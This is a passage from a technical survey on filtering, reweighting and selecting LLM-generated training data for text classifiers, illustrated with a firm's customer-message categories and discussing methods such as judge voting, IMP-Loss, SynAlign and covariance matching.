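The firm can have several language models label each candidate and keep those that most of the models give the intended label. If three models each mislabel 10% of messages, the majority is wrong on 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but on 10% when they all make the same mistakes. In practice the errors are likely to overlap, because language models learn from similar text. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes their label errors as dependent on context rather than random. Agreement can therefore remove mistakes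 that only one model makes, but it doesn't show that the firm's staff would choose the same label.

The voting rule also affects which examples remain. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) built training data for a filter that detects unsafe text, and dropped every text labelled unsafe that the judging models did not classify as unsafe. Some of these texts were presumably mislabelled, but others may have been disguised threats, which would have been the most useful examples for training the filter.

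Asking one model several times can also reveal doubtful labels. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model label real texts, then tried two ways of finding its mistakes: picking the labels it was least certain about, and picking those that changed when the prompt contained different examples. With each method, they replaced the suspect labels with human ones and trained a classifier on the result.

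| Labels used for training | Political manifestos, macro F1 | Toxic tweets, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.4 | 75.2 |
| Language model | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Least certain labels replaced | 62.5 | 61.4 |
| Changing labels replaced | 78.0 | 74.1 |

A label that changes between prompts seems to be a much better sign of an error than the model's own uncertainty, though part of the difference may come from replacing more labels. This check also requires labelling every text several times. The results don't show how well either check would work if the firm dropped the suspect texts instead. The model's errors were concentrated in the smaller classes, so dropping suspect texts could remove much of a rare class.

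A single model can also score each example. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B rated question-answer pairs about two books from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and only pairs rated 10 stayed in the two datasets. This shrank the datasets by 26% and 32% and removed about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as badly formed.

### When the generator is also the judge

Some researchers ask the generator to check its own texts. Pecher and colleagues did this and also checked a sample by hand. But checking texts one by one cannot correct low diversity, which they blamed for the early plateau in their results.

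Models may favour their own writing when judging examples, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked the answers. They tended to rank their own answers higher than the other models did, whether or not they had a scoring guide. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for question difficulty and answer quality and found no sign that models favoured answers from their own family. *PADMÉ* (2026) compared how accurately three models judged their own outputs and those of others. One was 9.1 points more accurate on its own, one was 15.7 points less accurate, and one was about the same. The paper attributes the differences mainly to some outputs being harder to judge.

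In label checks, a judge that shares the generator's misunderstanding of a class is a bigger problem than one that favours its own writing. A generator that treats every late refund as a dispute will approve its own mislabelled messages, even if it judges its own writing fairly. A model from another family is a better judge because it may not share the error. The judge should also get the firm's class definitions and choose a label without seeing the intended one. The firm needs to compare the judge's labels with labels from staff to find out whether the judge applies the definitions as they do.

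Other judge models may also favor machine-written text in general, as GPT-4o did in Zhu and colleagues' test. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found this bias in Llama models that compared summaries. Fine-tuning the judge on human-written data reduced the bias, and removed it for the smaller model.

### What a strict filter removes

Suppose a pool of 1,000 examples contains 150 with the wrong label. The other 850 are labelled correctly; 680 of them are typical of their class and 170 are unusual. A label check rejects most of the mislabelled examples, but also half of the 170 unusual ones.

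| Examples | Before | Share kept | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Correct and typical | 680 | 95% | 646 |
| Correct and unusual | 170 | 50% | 85 |
| Total | 1,000 | 76% | 761 |

The check cuts label noise from 15% to 3.9%, but it also cuts the share of unusual examples among the correct ones from 20% to 11.6%. Unusual examples are lost because a classifier or judge gives low scores both to wrongly labelled messages and to correct ones unlike those in its training data, so a low score doesn't show which kind a message is.

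Generating more candidates and filtering them the same way would leave both percentages unchanged. The firm could randomly drop 306 typical examples to bring the unusual share back to 20%, but if all 30 wrong ones remained, label noise would rise to 6.6%. A better option is for staff to review the 239 examples that the check rejected. They would find 119 correct ones, including all 85 missing unusual examples. Putting these 119 back would restore the unusual share to 20% and lower label noise to 3.4%, with 239 human checks instead of 1,000. Staff could also relabel the 120 wrong ones and use them in their proper classes.

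Whether the noise or the lost variety does more harm depends on the task. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), keeping only model-written programs that passed every automatic test discarded useful ones. Relaxing that rule moderately, or using a language model to judge the programs, raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 4 percentage points. By contrast, in *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples* (2026), which used medical data, removing the examples that were hardest to learn made results more consistent between runs and the data more diverse.

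The firm can set the cutoff by having people label a sample and counting how many errors pass at each score. Wu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering with Confidence*, turn this idea into a statistical guarantee. They generate several rewrites of each real text. For a calibration set of these texts, they score the rewrites using human ratings or another trusted measure. They then find, for each real text in the set, the lowest cutoff at which no more than a chosen number of bad rewrites would pass.

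The basic form of this method, called conformal prediction, sorts these values to set the final cutoff. With 99 calibration texts, using the 90th smallest value keeps the number of bad rewrites within the limit for a new text at least 90% of the time, if the new text comes from the same distribution. With n texts, a guarantee at level 1 − α requires the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only six takeover messages, a 90% guarantee would require a seventh value, so the highest possible guarantee is 6/7, or about 86%. Wu and colleagues use a more flexible version that adapts the cutoff to each text. It raised F1 by up to 4 points over other filters, but the guarantee limits only how many bad texts pass, not how many good ones the filter rejects.

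### Easy and hard examples

An example can have the right label and still teach a classifier very little. To find out which examples are worth keeping, Lago and colleagues recorded how a classifier's predictions changed during training. Let pₜ(y | x) be the probability that the classifier gives to the label y of text x at step t, out of T steps. They define three measures:

- Confidence is the average of pₜ(y | x) over the T steps.
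- Variability is the standard deviation of pₜ(y | x) over the same steps.
- Correctness is the share of steps at which y is the classifier's top prediction.

Suppose that throughout training, a model gives one film review's label a probability between 0.97 and 0.99, while the probability it gives another's rises from 0.45 to 0.60. If the label is always the top prediction, both reviews have a correctness of 100%, but their confidence, which is the average probability, is 0.98 for the first and 0.54 for the second. Texts with high confidence and low variability are easy to learn. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, often because the label is wrong. Texts with high variability are ambiguous.

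Lago and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on a third of each dataset, chosen by one of these measures or at random. The table shows accuracy on SST-5, the real film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. The first four columns are labelled with the model that wrote the training data.

| Training data | Llama | Olmo | Qwen | Gemma | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 40.7% | 43.0% | 40.4% | 38.3% | 58.1% |
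| Random third | 37.0% | 17.6% | 37.0% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| Highest correctness | 39.0% | 38.3% | 35.5% | 42.4% | 59.3% |
| Highest confidence | 17.6% | 38.6% | 28.9% | 19.9% | 56.5% |
| Highest variability | 17.6% | 38.2% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 51.6% |
| Lowest confidence | 37.9% | 12.6% | 18.1% | 37.6% | 33.2% |

Keeping the third of examples with the highest correctness worked best overall. With human-written data, it beat the full set by 1.2 points. With synthetic data, it averaged 38.8%, against 40.6% for the full sets, and beat the full set only for Gemma. The filter made the training set smaller with little loss in performance, but nearly all of the gap to human-written data remained.

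Some of the lowest scores probably come from failed training runs, in which the classifier gave every example the same label. Exactly 17.6% of the test sentences are neutral, so a classifier that labels everything neutral gets that score. Scores of 12.6% and 18.1% match the shares of very negative and very positive sentences. All these classifiers also scored exactly 20.0% on Yelp reviews, the score from giving every review the same grade, since the five grades are equally common. Training on the random third of Olmo's data failed in this way too, so a failure doesn't prove that the selected examples were bad.

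Even so, the highest-confidence third worked well for human-written data and badly for three of the four synthetic sets, probably because even the easiest sentences by many different reviewers vary a good deal. Synthetic sentences are mostly easy and typical to begin with, so the easiest third may contain little besides obvious praise and complaints, with few examples that separate "positive" from "very positive". Selecting by correctness removes examples that the classifier keeps getting wrong, but doesn't favor the obvious ones.

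Lago and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the pattern doesn't hold in every experiment. On tweets with several emotions, the highest-confidence third of Qwen's data scored higher than the full set (44.4% against 40.8%), but the highest-confidence third of the human-written data scored lower than the full human-written set (51.5% against 59.0%). When they repeated the sentiment experiment in Spanish and French, the highest-confidence thirds of the synthetic data scored between 31.0% and 39.8%, with no failed runs.

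These measures can find isolated errors but not consistent ones, unless the classifier learns from real data. For example, if the generator labels every late refund as a dispute, a classifier trained on the pool will learn that rule, and the wrong examples will have high correctness. Gradient-based filters avoid this problem by checking each example against real data. Synthetic texts that are easy for one classifier are often hard for another, more often than human-written texts are, so the firm should compute the measures with the classifier it plans to use.

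### Close to the real examples or far from them

*The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification* (Sorahi, Tang and Kazemian, 2026) tests whether synthetic examples' distance from real ones matters when the labels are right. The task is to decide whether the word "look" in a sentence draws attention, introduces a command, organises what the speaker is saying ("look, I don't agree") or expresses emotion ("oh, look!"). Of the 410 real sentences, 287 used "look" to draw attention and only 18 used it to express emotion. Llama 3.1 wrote more sentences for the three rarer classes, and the researchers kept only sentences that two experts approved.

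The researchers divided the synthetic sentences in each class into three equal groups by their average distance from the real training sentences of that class. "Near" therefore means close to the centre of the class. They describe the groups as positions relative to the decision boundary, but they did not measure distance to the boundary or to other classes. Each augmented training set had 287 examples per class, and all the test sentences were real.

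| Synthetic sentences added | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.726 |
| Near | 0.499 | 0.707 |
| Middle | 0.466 | 0.716 |
| Far | 0.474 | 0.695 |
| Random | 0.486 | 0.712 |
| Equal mix of near, middle and far | 0.494 | 0.718 |

Macro F1 rose in every case, but most of the gain came from adding synthetic sentences of any kind. The near group scored only 0.013 higher than a random selection, while scores for a single method typically varied by about 0.06 between the five data splits. F1 for the emotional use of "look" rose from 0.14 to 0.36 with near sentences and to 0.34 with random ones, but each test set had only three or four real examples of it.

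AUC, the area under the ROC curve, did not improve. It depends only on how the classifier ranks sentences, while F1 also depends on which class it chooses. Suppose a classifier gives three messages a 5%, 20% and 30% chance of being takeovers, and only the last one is. With a cutoff of 50%, it misses the takeover. After training on more takeover examples, it gives them 20%, 45% and 60%. It now finds the takeover, but the ranking hasn't changed. Sorahi and colleagues conclude that the synthetic sentences moved the decision boundary in this way, without improving the underlying probabilities. Lowering the cutoff for rare classes, or giving their real examples more weight, might have achieved much of the F1 gain without synthetic sentences, but the researchers did not try either.

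Expert review may also explain why distance made so little difference. In an unreviewed pool, texts far from the real examples are more likely to have the wrong label, so removing them reduces noise. After review, the distant texts are mostly unusual but correctly labelled, so there is less reason to drop them. If the firm cannot review its whole pool, it can keep the closest messages automatically and have staff check a sample of the distant ones. It can also give doubtful messages a lower weight instead of dropping them, though in Schindler and Ruz's experiments soft weights improved on a hard cutoff by only 0.22 points.

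## Weighting and resampling synthetic examples to match real data

Filtering evaluates each message separately, so it can't correct a pool in which every message is good but some kinds are too common or too rare. If late fees come up in a third of real billing messages but only a tenth of synthetic ones, the classifier is trained on too few complaints about late fees. To correct this, the firm can multiply each message's loss by a weight, or resample the pool so that some messages appear several times and others not at all. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) points out that filtering is a special case of weighting, because dropping an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

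### Why the ratio of P to Q works

Let ℓ(x, y) be the classifier's loss on text x with label y. The firm wants a low average loss on real messages, but most of its training messages are synthetic. Multiplying each loss by the importance weight P/Q turns the synthetic average into the real one:

E_Q[(P/Q)·ℓ] = Σ Q(x, y) · [P(x, y)/Q(x, y)] · ℓ(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(x, y) = E_P[ℓ]

In the late-fee example, the weight is (1/3)/(1/10) = 3.33 for messages about late fees and (2/3)/(9/10) = 0.74 for other billing messages. Suppose the classifier has a loss of 1.2 on late-fee messages and 0.3 on the others. The unweighted average loss on the synthetic messages is 0.39, which is too low. The weighted average is 0.1 × 3.33 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.60, the same as the average on real messages.

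Weighting can't make up for kinds of message that the generator never writes, because Q cancels only where it is above zero. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), reweighting 20,000 continuations generated by the language model OLMo raised one diversity score from 241 to 285, but only by moving probability among those existing continuations.

The weight splits into two factors:

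P(x, y)/Q(x, y) = [P(x)/Q(x)] · [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)]

The first factor corrects how often each kind of text occurs, and the second corrects the labels. The firm has to estimate both from a few hundred real messages. Most methods estimate one factor and assume the other equals 1.

### Estimating the input ratio

A classifier that tells real messages from synthetic ones also provides an estimate of the first factor. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives text x a probability d(x) of being real, then

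P(x)/Q(x) ≈ d(x)/(1 − d(x))

A synthetic message with a 20% chance of being real gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a 75% chance gets a weight of 3. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), a resource for recommendation systems, weights synthetic descriptions this way, using human-written plots as the real texts. It also clips the weights to a fixed range to keep them numerically stable.

The method works badly when real and synthetic messages are easy to tell apart, as they often are. Nearly every synthetic message then gets a weight close to zero, while the occasional one that the classifier rates 99% likely to be real gets a weight of 99. If the classifier relies on length, the messages with the highest weights may just be the shortest. Because the classifier uses only the text, a realistic message with the wrong label also gets a high weight.

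### IMP-Loss and the label ratio

Kuo and colleagues estimate the second factor instead. Their first method, IMP-Loss (short for "importance loss"), uses two extra classifiers. The quality checker, P′, trains on a small set of real examples, and the diversity checker, Q̂, trains on the synthetic pool. Each synthetic example then gets the weight

w = P′(y | x)/Q̂(y | x)

and the final classifier trains on the weighted pool. The probabilities in this table are invented.

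| Synthetic message | Label | P′ | Q̂ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?" (mislabelled) | Refund dispute | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| "Why did you charge me a late fee?" (redundant) | Billing | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| "I never ordered the parcel you just shipped" (informative) | Account takeover | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |

The first message has little influence because the quality checker gives its label a low probability. Both checkers give the second message's label a high probability, so its weight stays near 1. The third message counts double because the real data support its label more strongly than the rest of the pool does.

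These weights can correct a consistent labelling error, unlike measures computed from the pool alone. Suppose the generator labels every late refund as a dispute. The diversity checker learns this rule and gives such labels a probability of 0.95. A quality checker that has learned how the firm's staff label late refunds might give them 0.10, so the weight is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11.

The weights therefore depend on the quality checker's accuracy, which is lowest on rare classes. After training on six takeover messages, the checker might give the message about the unordered parcel a 5% chance of being a takeover instead of 60%. Its weight would fall from 2 to 0.17, and the firm would lose most of the benefit of one of its best synthetic examples.

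IMP-Loss also leaves the inputs as they are. Putting its ideal weight into the expected loss gives

E_Q[w·ℓ] = Σ Q(x) Σ P(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

where the first sum is over texts and the second over labels. This equals the real loss if Q(x) = P(x), and Kuo and colleagues assume that a careful prompt makes the two approximately equal. Generated text is usually cleaner and narrower than real text, so the assumption rarely holds closely. A polished billing message and a misspelt one both get a weight near 1 if their labels are equally clear, however rare misspellings are in the pool.

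The real class shares do affect the weights of ambiguous texts. "You charged me for the thing I sent back" has an 88% chance of being about billing among real messages but only a 50% chance in the balanced pool. A copy labelled as billing gets a weight of 1.76, and a copy labelled as a refund dispute gets 0.24. These weights are right for overall accuracy, but they work against refund disputes, the rarer class.

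### DIMP-Loss and its cost

The second method, DIMP-Loss (the D is for "dynamic"), replaces the diversity checker with the classifier in training. At step t, the weight is

wₜ = P′(y | x)/pₜ(y | x)

Kuo and colleagues derive it by asking which synthetic example, if the classifier trained on it next, would most raise the probability of the correct labels in the small real set. Testing every example this way would take thousands of separate updates. By Bayes' rule, the best example is also the one whose own label would increase in probability by the largest ratio if the classifier trained on the real set. Computing this exactly would still require more training at every step, so they approximate it with the fixed quality checker.

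The weights now change as the classifier learns. At the start, when it gives each of the firm's four classes a probability of 25%, the unordered-parcel message has a weight of 0.60/0.25 = 2.4. Once the classifier gives the takeover label a probability of 90%, the weight drops to 0.67, and training focuses more on examples the classifier has not yet learned. But the ratio has no upper limit. The mislabelled parcel message starts with a weight of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, which rises to 5 if the classifier later gives the wrong label a probability of only 1%. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, wrong labels had lower weights on average than correct ones throughout training, but capping the weights would be a sensible precaution.

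With 10,012 synthetic examples, ordinary training took 333 seconds and DIMP-Loss took 372 seconds. IMP-Loss took 733 seconds because it trains on the synthetic examples twice, once for the diversity checker and once for the final classifier. SunGen, which learns a separate weight for every example, took 2,680 seconds.

### How well the label weights work

The researchers tested both methods on financial sentiment, irony in tweets and paraphrase detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote between 3,000 and 10,012 examples per task, with eight real ones in each prompt. The small real sets had 200 to 408 examples, and the large ones had 2,862 to 3,668. The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier on real test data.

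| Training data and method | Financial | Irony | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set | 78.05% | 62.50% | 73.16% |
| Synthetic, unweighted | 77.39% | 76.91% | 72.00% |
| Synthetic, quality checker only | 81.35% | 77.68% | 74.72% |
| Synthetic, IMP-Loss | 82.09% | 81.89% | 75.83% |
| Synthetic, DIMP-Loss | 82.67% | 78.44% | 75.83% |
| Large real set | 84.74% | 68.75% | 80.92% |

On financial sentiment, DIMP-Loss closed 5.3 points of the 7.4-point gap between training on unweighted synthetic data and training on the large real set. Weighting by the quality checker's probability alone closed 4 points, so most of the gain came from giving doubtful labels less influence. On paraphrases, DIMP-Loss closed less than half of the gap.

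The irony results are odd because even unweighted synthetic tweets trained a classifier 8 points more accurate than 2,862 real tweets did, and IMP-Loss widened the lead to 13 points. With 784 test tweets, chance is an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues had also found that synthetic data trained a better irony classifier than real data, but Kuo and colleagues based their prompts on that work and also used GPT-3.5, so the two results are only partly independent. The derivation of the weights can't explain the lead, since ideal weights would at best make 3,000 synthetic tweets as useful as 3,000 real ones. Perhaps the synthetic tweets express irony more plainly and so are easier to learn from, but the researchers did not test this.

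DIMP-Loss may work partly by making the classifier imitate the quality checker. Kuo and colleagues show mathematically that lowering this loss also pushes the classifier's predictions towards the checker's, as in knowledge distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. But the final classifier beat the checker on all three tasks, including by 16 points on irony, so imitation doesn't fully explain its performance.

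They also damaged real training data on purpose, randomly changing the labels in one part and duplicating the examples in another. For financial sentiment, they added 452 unrelated tweets as well, and accuracy was 78.4% with ordinary training and 82.6% with DIMP-Loss. The untouched examples had the highest average weights. The diversity checker would have done harm on its own, because wrong labels are hard to predict and dividing by a low probability gives them a high weight.

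The published figures are somewhat flattering for several reasons. The table reports the best of four runs. The small real set also supplied the prompt examples, trained the quality checker and determined which version of the final classifier to keep. A firm that reuses its 300 messages in this way needs other real messages for the final test.

The two checkers can differ in size. When a larger BERT model was trained with DIMP-Loss and the same small quality checker, accuracy on financial sentiment rose from 80.5% to 83.3%. A diversity checker smaller than the final classifier is riskier. On irony, it lowered the larger model's accuracy from 78.8% to 74.2%, and one of matching size only brought accuracy back to 78.8%.

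### SynAlign and the average embedding

SynAlign, a method from Ren and colleagues, works on the inputs. It first tries to get the right kinds of text into the pool, then adjusts the amount of each kind.

SynAlign chooses demonstrations using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that tracks how much is still unknown about each real text. Every text starts with an uncertainty of 1. SynAlign picks the most uncertain text and its nearest neighbours as demonstrations, sets their uncertainty to zero and lowers it for similar texts. It repeats this until every text's uncertainty is below a threshold. For each group of demonstrations, the generator summarises attributes such as topic, language habits and length, then writes new texts from that summary.

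The last step finds weights that minimise the MMD between real and synthetic embeddings. SynAlign simplifies the calculation by projecting the embeddings onto random directions θ and minimising

E_θ[(θ·x̄ − θ·ȳ_w)²]

where x̄ is the average real embedding and ȳ_w is the weighted average of the synthetic ones. It then draws a new training set from the pool, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.

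Because the projections are linear, this objective compares only averages. In the earlier one-number example, with real messages at −1 and +1, putting all the weight on synthetic messages at 0 gives a perfect score, but so does splitting the weight equally between synthetic messages at −1 and +1. A real pool has thousands of weights to set, while an embedding has only a few hundred numbers, so many very different weightings can match the average equally well.

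Ren and colleagues tested SynAlign on film reviews with two classes (SST-2), news with four classes (AG News) and Amazon reviews with 23 classes. They added the synthetic texts to full real training sets of 13,800 to 120,000 examples, so the results don't show how SynAlign performs when labels are scarce. The table shows accuracy for BERT. AttrPrompt is Yu and colleagues' attribute method.

| Synthetic data | SST-2 | AG News | Amazon |
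|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.48% | 92.86% | 82.04% |
| Simple prompts | 92.64% | 94.03% | 82.74% |
| AttrPrompt | 92.60% | 94.41% | 83.05% |
| SynAlign, random subset | 92.86% | 94.29% | 82.04% |
| SynAlign, full pool | 92.92% | 94.60% | 83.74% |
| SynAlign, MMD weights | 93.30% | 94.75% | 83.81% |

The weighted sample beat a random subset of the same size by 0.4 to 1.8 points, but it beat the full pool by only 0.07 to 0.38. With DistilBERT, it beat the random subset by 0.2 to 0.8 points but trailed the full pool by 0.4 points on Amazon. The Amazon test set has about 1,200 reviews, so even the 1.8-point lead amounts to about 21 reviews, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. For a firm that can train on the full pool, the MMD weights added very little. The attribute summaries seem to have mattered more. Writing from a summary instead of directly from the examples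 raised accuracy by 0.36 points on AG News and 0.62 on Amazon.

The distance between real and synthetic data does not predict these results. On SST-2, SynAlign's texts were far closer to the real ones than those from simple prompts (a Wasserstein distance of 0.008 against 0.192). On the other two datasets, simple prompts gave the closest texts (0.047 against SynAlign's 0.052 on AG News, and 0.093 against 0.107 on Amazon), but classifiers trained on them were less accurate. AttrPrompt's texts were the farthest from the real ones on both datasets, and they also produced more accurate classifiers than simple prompts did. In these cases, being farther from the real data did no harm if the texts were more varied or had clearer labels.

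Ren and colleagues also used SynAlign for app store search advertising. They added hundreds of thousands of weighted synthetic queries to the training data, and over a week the revenue measure RPM was 2.86% higher than in a control group that used only real queries. This supports adding synthetic queries to long-tailed search data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because no group used unweighted synthetic queries.

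### Matching the spread instead of the average

*High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues, 2025) finds that when a model is trained on real and synthetic data together, the covariance of the synthetic data matters but its average hardly does. The covariance describes how widely the data spread in each direction and which features vary together. This finding seems to contradict SynAlign's design.

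They study linear regression within a single class. Real and synthetic outcomes follow the same rule,

y = x·β + noise

but the inputs have different means and different covariances, Σₜ for the real data and Σₛ for the synthetic data. The model has p coefficients and trains on n examples in total, with more than p from each source. Rezaei and colleagues prove that as n and p grow together, the model's excess error on real data (the part above the unavoidable noise) approaches

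(σ²/n) · Tr[(α₁MᵀM + α₂I)⁻¹], with M = Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ^(−1/2)

Here σ² is the noise variance, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and α₁ and α₂ are positive numbers that add to 1 − p/n. Neither mean appears in the formula. If the overall scale of M is fixed, the error is lowest when Σₛ is proportional to Σₜ, which means the synthetic data vary in the same directions as the real data and in the same relative amounts.

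The excess error is then σ²p/(n − p). With p = 600 coefficients and n = 1,200 real examples, it equals σ². Adding 1,200 synthetic examples with a matching covariance reduces it to σ²/3.

A shift in the mean moves all the synthetic data in one direction out of hundreds, and the real examples are enough to learn the coefficient for that direction. The result therefore depends on including real data. Rezaei and colleagues show that the means do affect the error when the model trains on synthetic data alone.

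For each class separately, covariance matching starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real data. The distance is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the one-number example, two messages at 0 satisfy SynAlign's objective. Messages at 9 and 11 satisfy covariance matching because they have the right spread, even though they are far from any real message.

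All the tests used images. In the main ones, the researchers had 200 real CIFAR-10 images per class and selected 800 more per class from 10,000 synthetic ones. The first synthetic pool came from generators deliberately restricted to produce narrow sets of images, and the second came from three text-to-image models. Classifiers trained from scratch had the following accuracy over ten runs.

| Images added to the real ones | Restricted generators | Text-to-image models |
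|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Random | 49.4% | 51.3% |
| Closest to the class centre | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| From clusters near real images | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| Covariance matching | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| More real images | 61.1% | 61.1% |

Covariance matching beat random selection by 4.6 and 3.2 points. Its lead over the cluster rule was smaller than the variation between runs, about 2 points. On ImageNet-100, with text-to-image models, it beat random selection by 3.2 points but was slightly behind three simpler rules. It clearly beat the cluster rule when 8,000 of the 10,000 candidates in each class were copies of two images, because adding copies does not reproduce the spread of the real data.

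These gains over random selection are larger than SynAlign's. This may be because the image experiments kept only 8% of each pool, while SynAlign kept between 38% and 75%, and the selection method matters more when more examples are rejected.

Nobody has shown that the result holds for a class with six real messages. Six points can vary in at most five directions, while a text embedding has hundreds, so the firm would be matching its pool to a very poor estimate of the real spread. The theory also assumes that real and synthetic data share one labelling rule, and it treats each class in isolation. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that classes may behave differently when they are very imbalanced or closely related, and takeovers and refund disputes are both very imbalanced and closely related.

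### How many examples remain after weighting

Uneven weights make a large pool behave like a small one. If examples are independent and their losses vary equally, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over

effective sample size = (Σw)²/Σw²

examples. Suppose 900 of 1,000 synthetic takeover messages have a weight of 0.1 and the other 100 have a weight of 9.1. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 8,290, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/8,290, or about 121. The 100 heavy messages supply 91% of the total weight. Tigre and Souto use the same measure for simulated survey panels, where 10,000 respondents can be worth only 100 after weighting.

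Resampling has the same problem. If the firm draws 1,000 messages with replacement in proportion to these weights, about 910 will be copies of the same 100 messages.

Capping the weights makes them more even but corrects less of the gap between the synthetic and real data. With a cap of 3, the effective sample size rises to 167, and the heavy messages' share falls from 91% to 77%. With a cap of 1, the figures are 331 and 53%. The firm could instead generate ten times as many candidates, which would bring the effective sample size to about 1,200 without a cap. Asking the generator for more messages like the 100 heavy ones would cost less.

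Effective sample size measures only how even the weights are, not whether they are right. Equal weights on 1,000 useless messages would give the maximum value of 1,000. Weights estimated from a handful of real messages also contain errors that the formula doesn't include. *Data Optimization for LLMs* warns that badly calibrated weights can destabilise training or exaggerate a narrow signal.

### Why weights can fade during training

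Even correct weights may have little effect on a neural network that trains for long enough. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the classifiers labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the effect had almost vanished. Classifiers with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, about as often as classifiers that differed only in their random starting point (78%). *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports results consistent with these from a small replication.

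When a simple model can't label every training message correctly, the weights influence which errors it makes. A large network can usually fit every message, which leaves no training errors for the weights to influence. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory behind this. For linear classifiers whose training data can be separated perfectly, long training leads to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of the same point, and extra copies don't change the widest margin because it depends only on where the points lie.

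Dropping an example is therefore different from giving it a low weight. A mislabelled message with a weight of 0.1 has less influence at first, but the network can still memorise it eventually, which it can't do if the message is removed. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class had a lasting effect on predictions, while weighting the loss did not. Resampling falls in between, because extra copies lose their effect over time but messages that were never drawn stay out of training.

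The problem may be small in ordinary fine-tuning. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, and with the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the three or four passes usually used in fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues used five to seven, and their weighted classifiers were still ahead after five. A firm that trains for much longer, perhaps because it has few examples, should compare weighted and unweighted classifiers at several stages to check whether the weights still matter.

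Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weighting helps early in training. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and ten of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace and was doing well on them by step 70. In their mathematical model, training with and without weights eventually gives the same result. Stopping early therefore preserves the benefit, but finding the best stopping point requires real validation data, which are scarcest for rare classes.

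Other remedies change the training method. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. With L2 regularisation, however, the strength of the weighting depends on the size of the penalty, and it is unclear how to choose that size.

Wang and colleagues change the loss function so that weights still matter when the classifier gets examples right by a large margin. Cross-entropy falls roughly as e^(−z), where z is the margin. Since 9.1·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.2)), a weight of 9.1 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.2, which matters when the margin is 3 but hardly at all when it is 300. Their loss replaces the exponential with a power such as 1/z, so a weight of 9.1 is like dividing the margin by 9.1, which matters however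 large the margin is. On two image datasets, classifiers trained with their weighted loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues did not test the loss on text.

The firm could also keep the language model fixed and train only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) shows that weights still work there, but that the usual weights are too weak when the layer has nearly as many parameters as there are examples. For two classes, the usual weight for the rarer one is the ratio of the class shares, so a class with 20% of the examples gets a weight of 4. With one parameter for every five examples, the paper's formula gives 7. The formula assumes normally distributed features and a squared-error loss, and it applies to whole classes. A firm that weights individual messages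 would therefore have to try several strengths and compare the results on real messages.

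## Choosing examples by their effect on loss on real data

Matching the pool to real messages helps only if a closer match trains a better classifier, and in SynAlign's results it sometimes didn't. The firm can instead select synthetic messages by whether training on them lowers the classifier's loss on real ones. The change in loss from training on a message is called its influence. To measure it exactly, the firm would have to retrain the classifier once for each of its 4,000 candidates, so most methods estimate it from gradients.

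### The effect of one training step

Let L(θ) be the average loss on real messages of a classifier with parameters θ, and let g_r be its gradient. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on one synthetic message. A training step of size η on that message moves the parameters to

θ′ = θ − η·g_s

If the step is small, the real loss changes by about its gradient times the change in the parameters:

L(θ′) − L(θ) ≈ g_r · (θ′ − θ) = −η·(g_r · g_s)

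The message's score is the inner product g_r · g_s. A positive score predicts that the step will lower the real loss, and a negative score predicts an increase.

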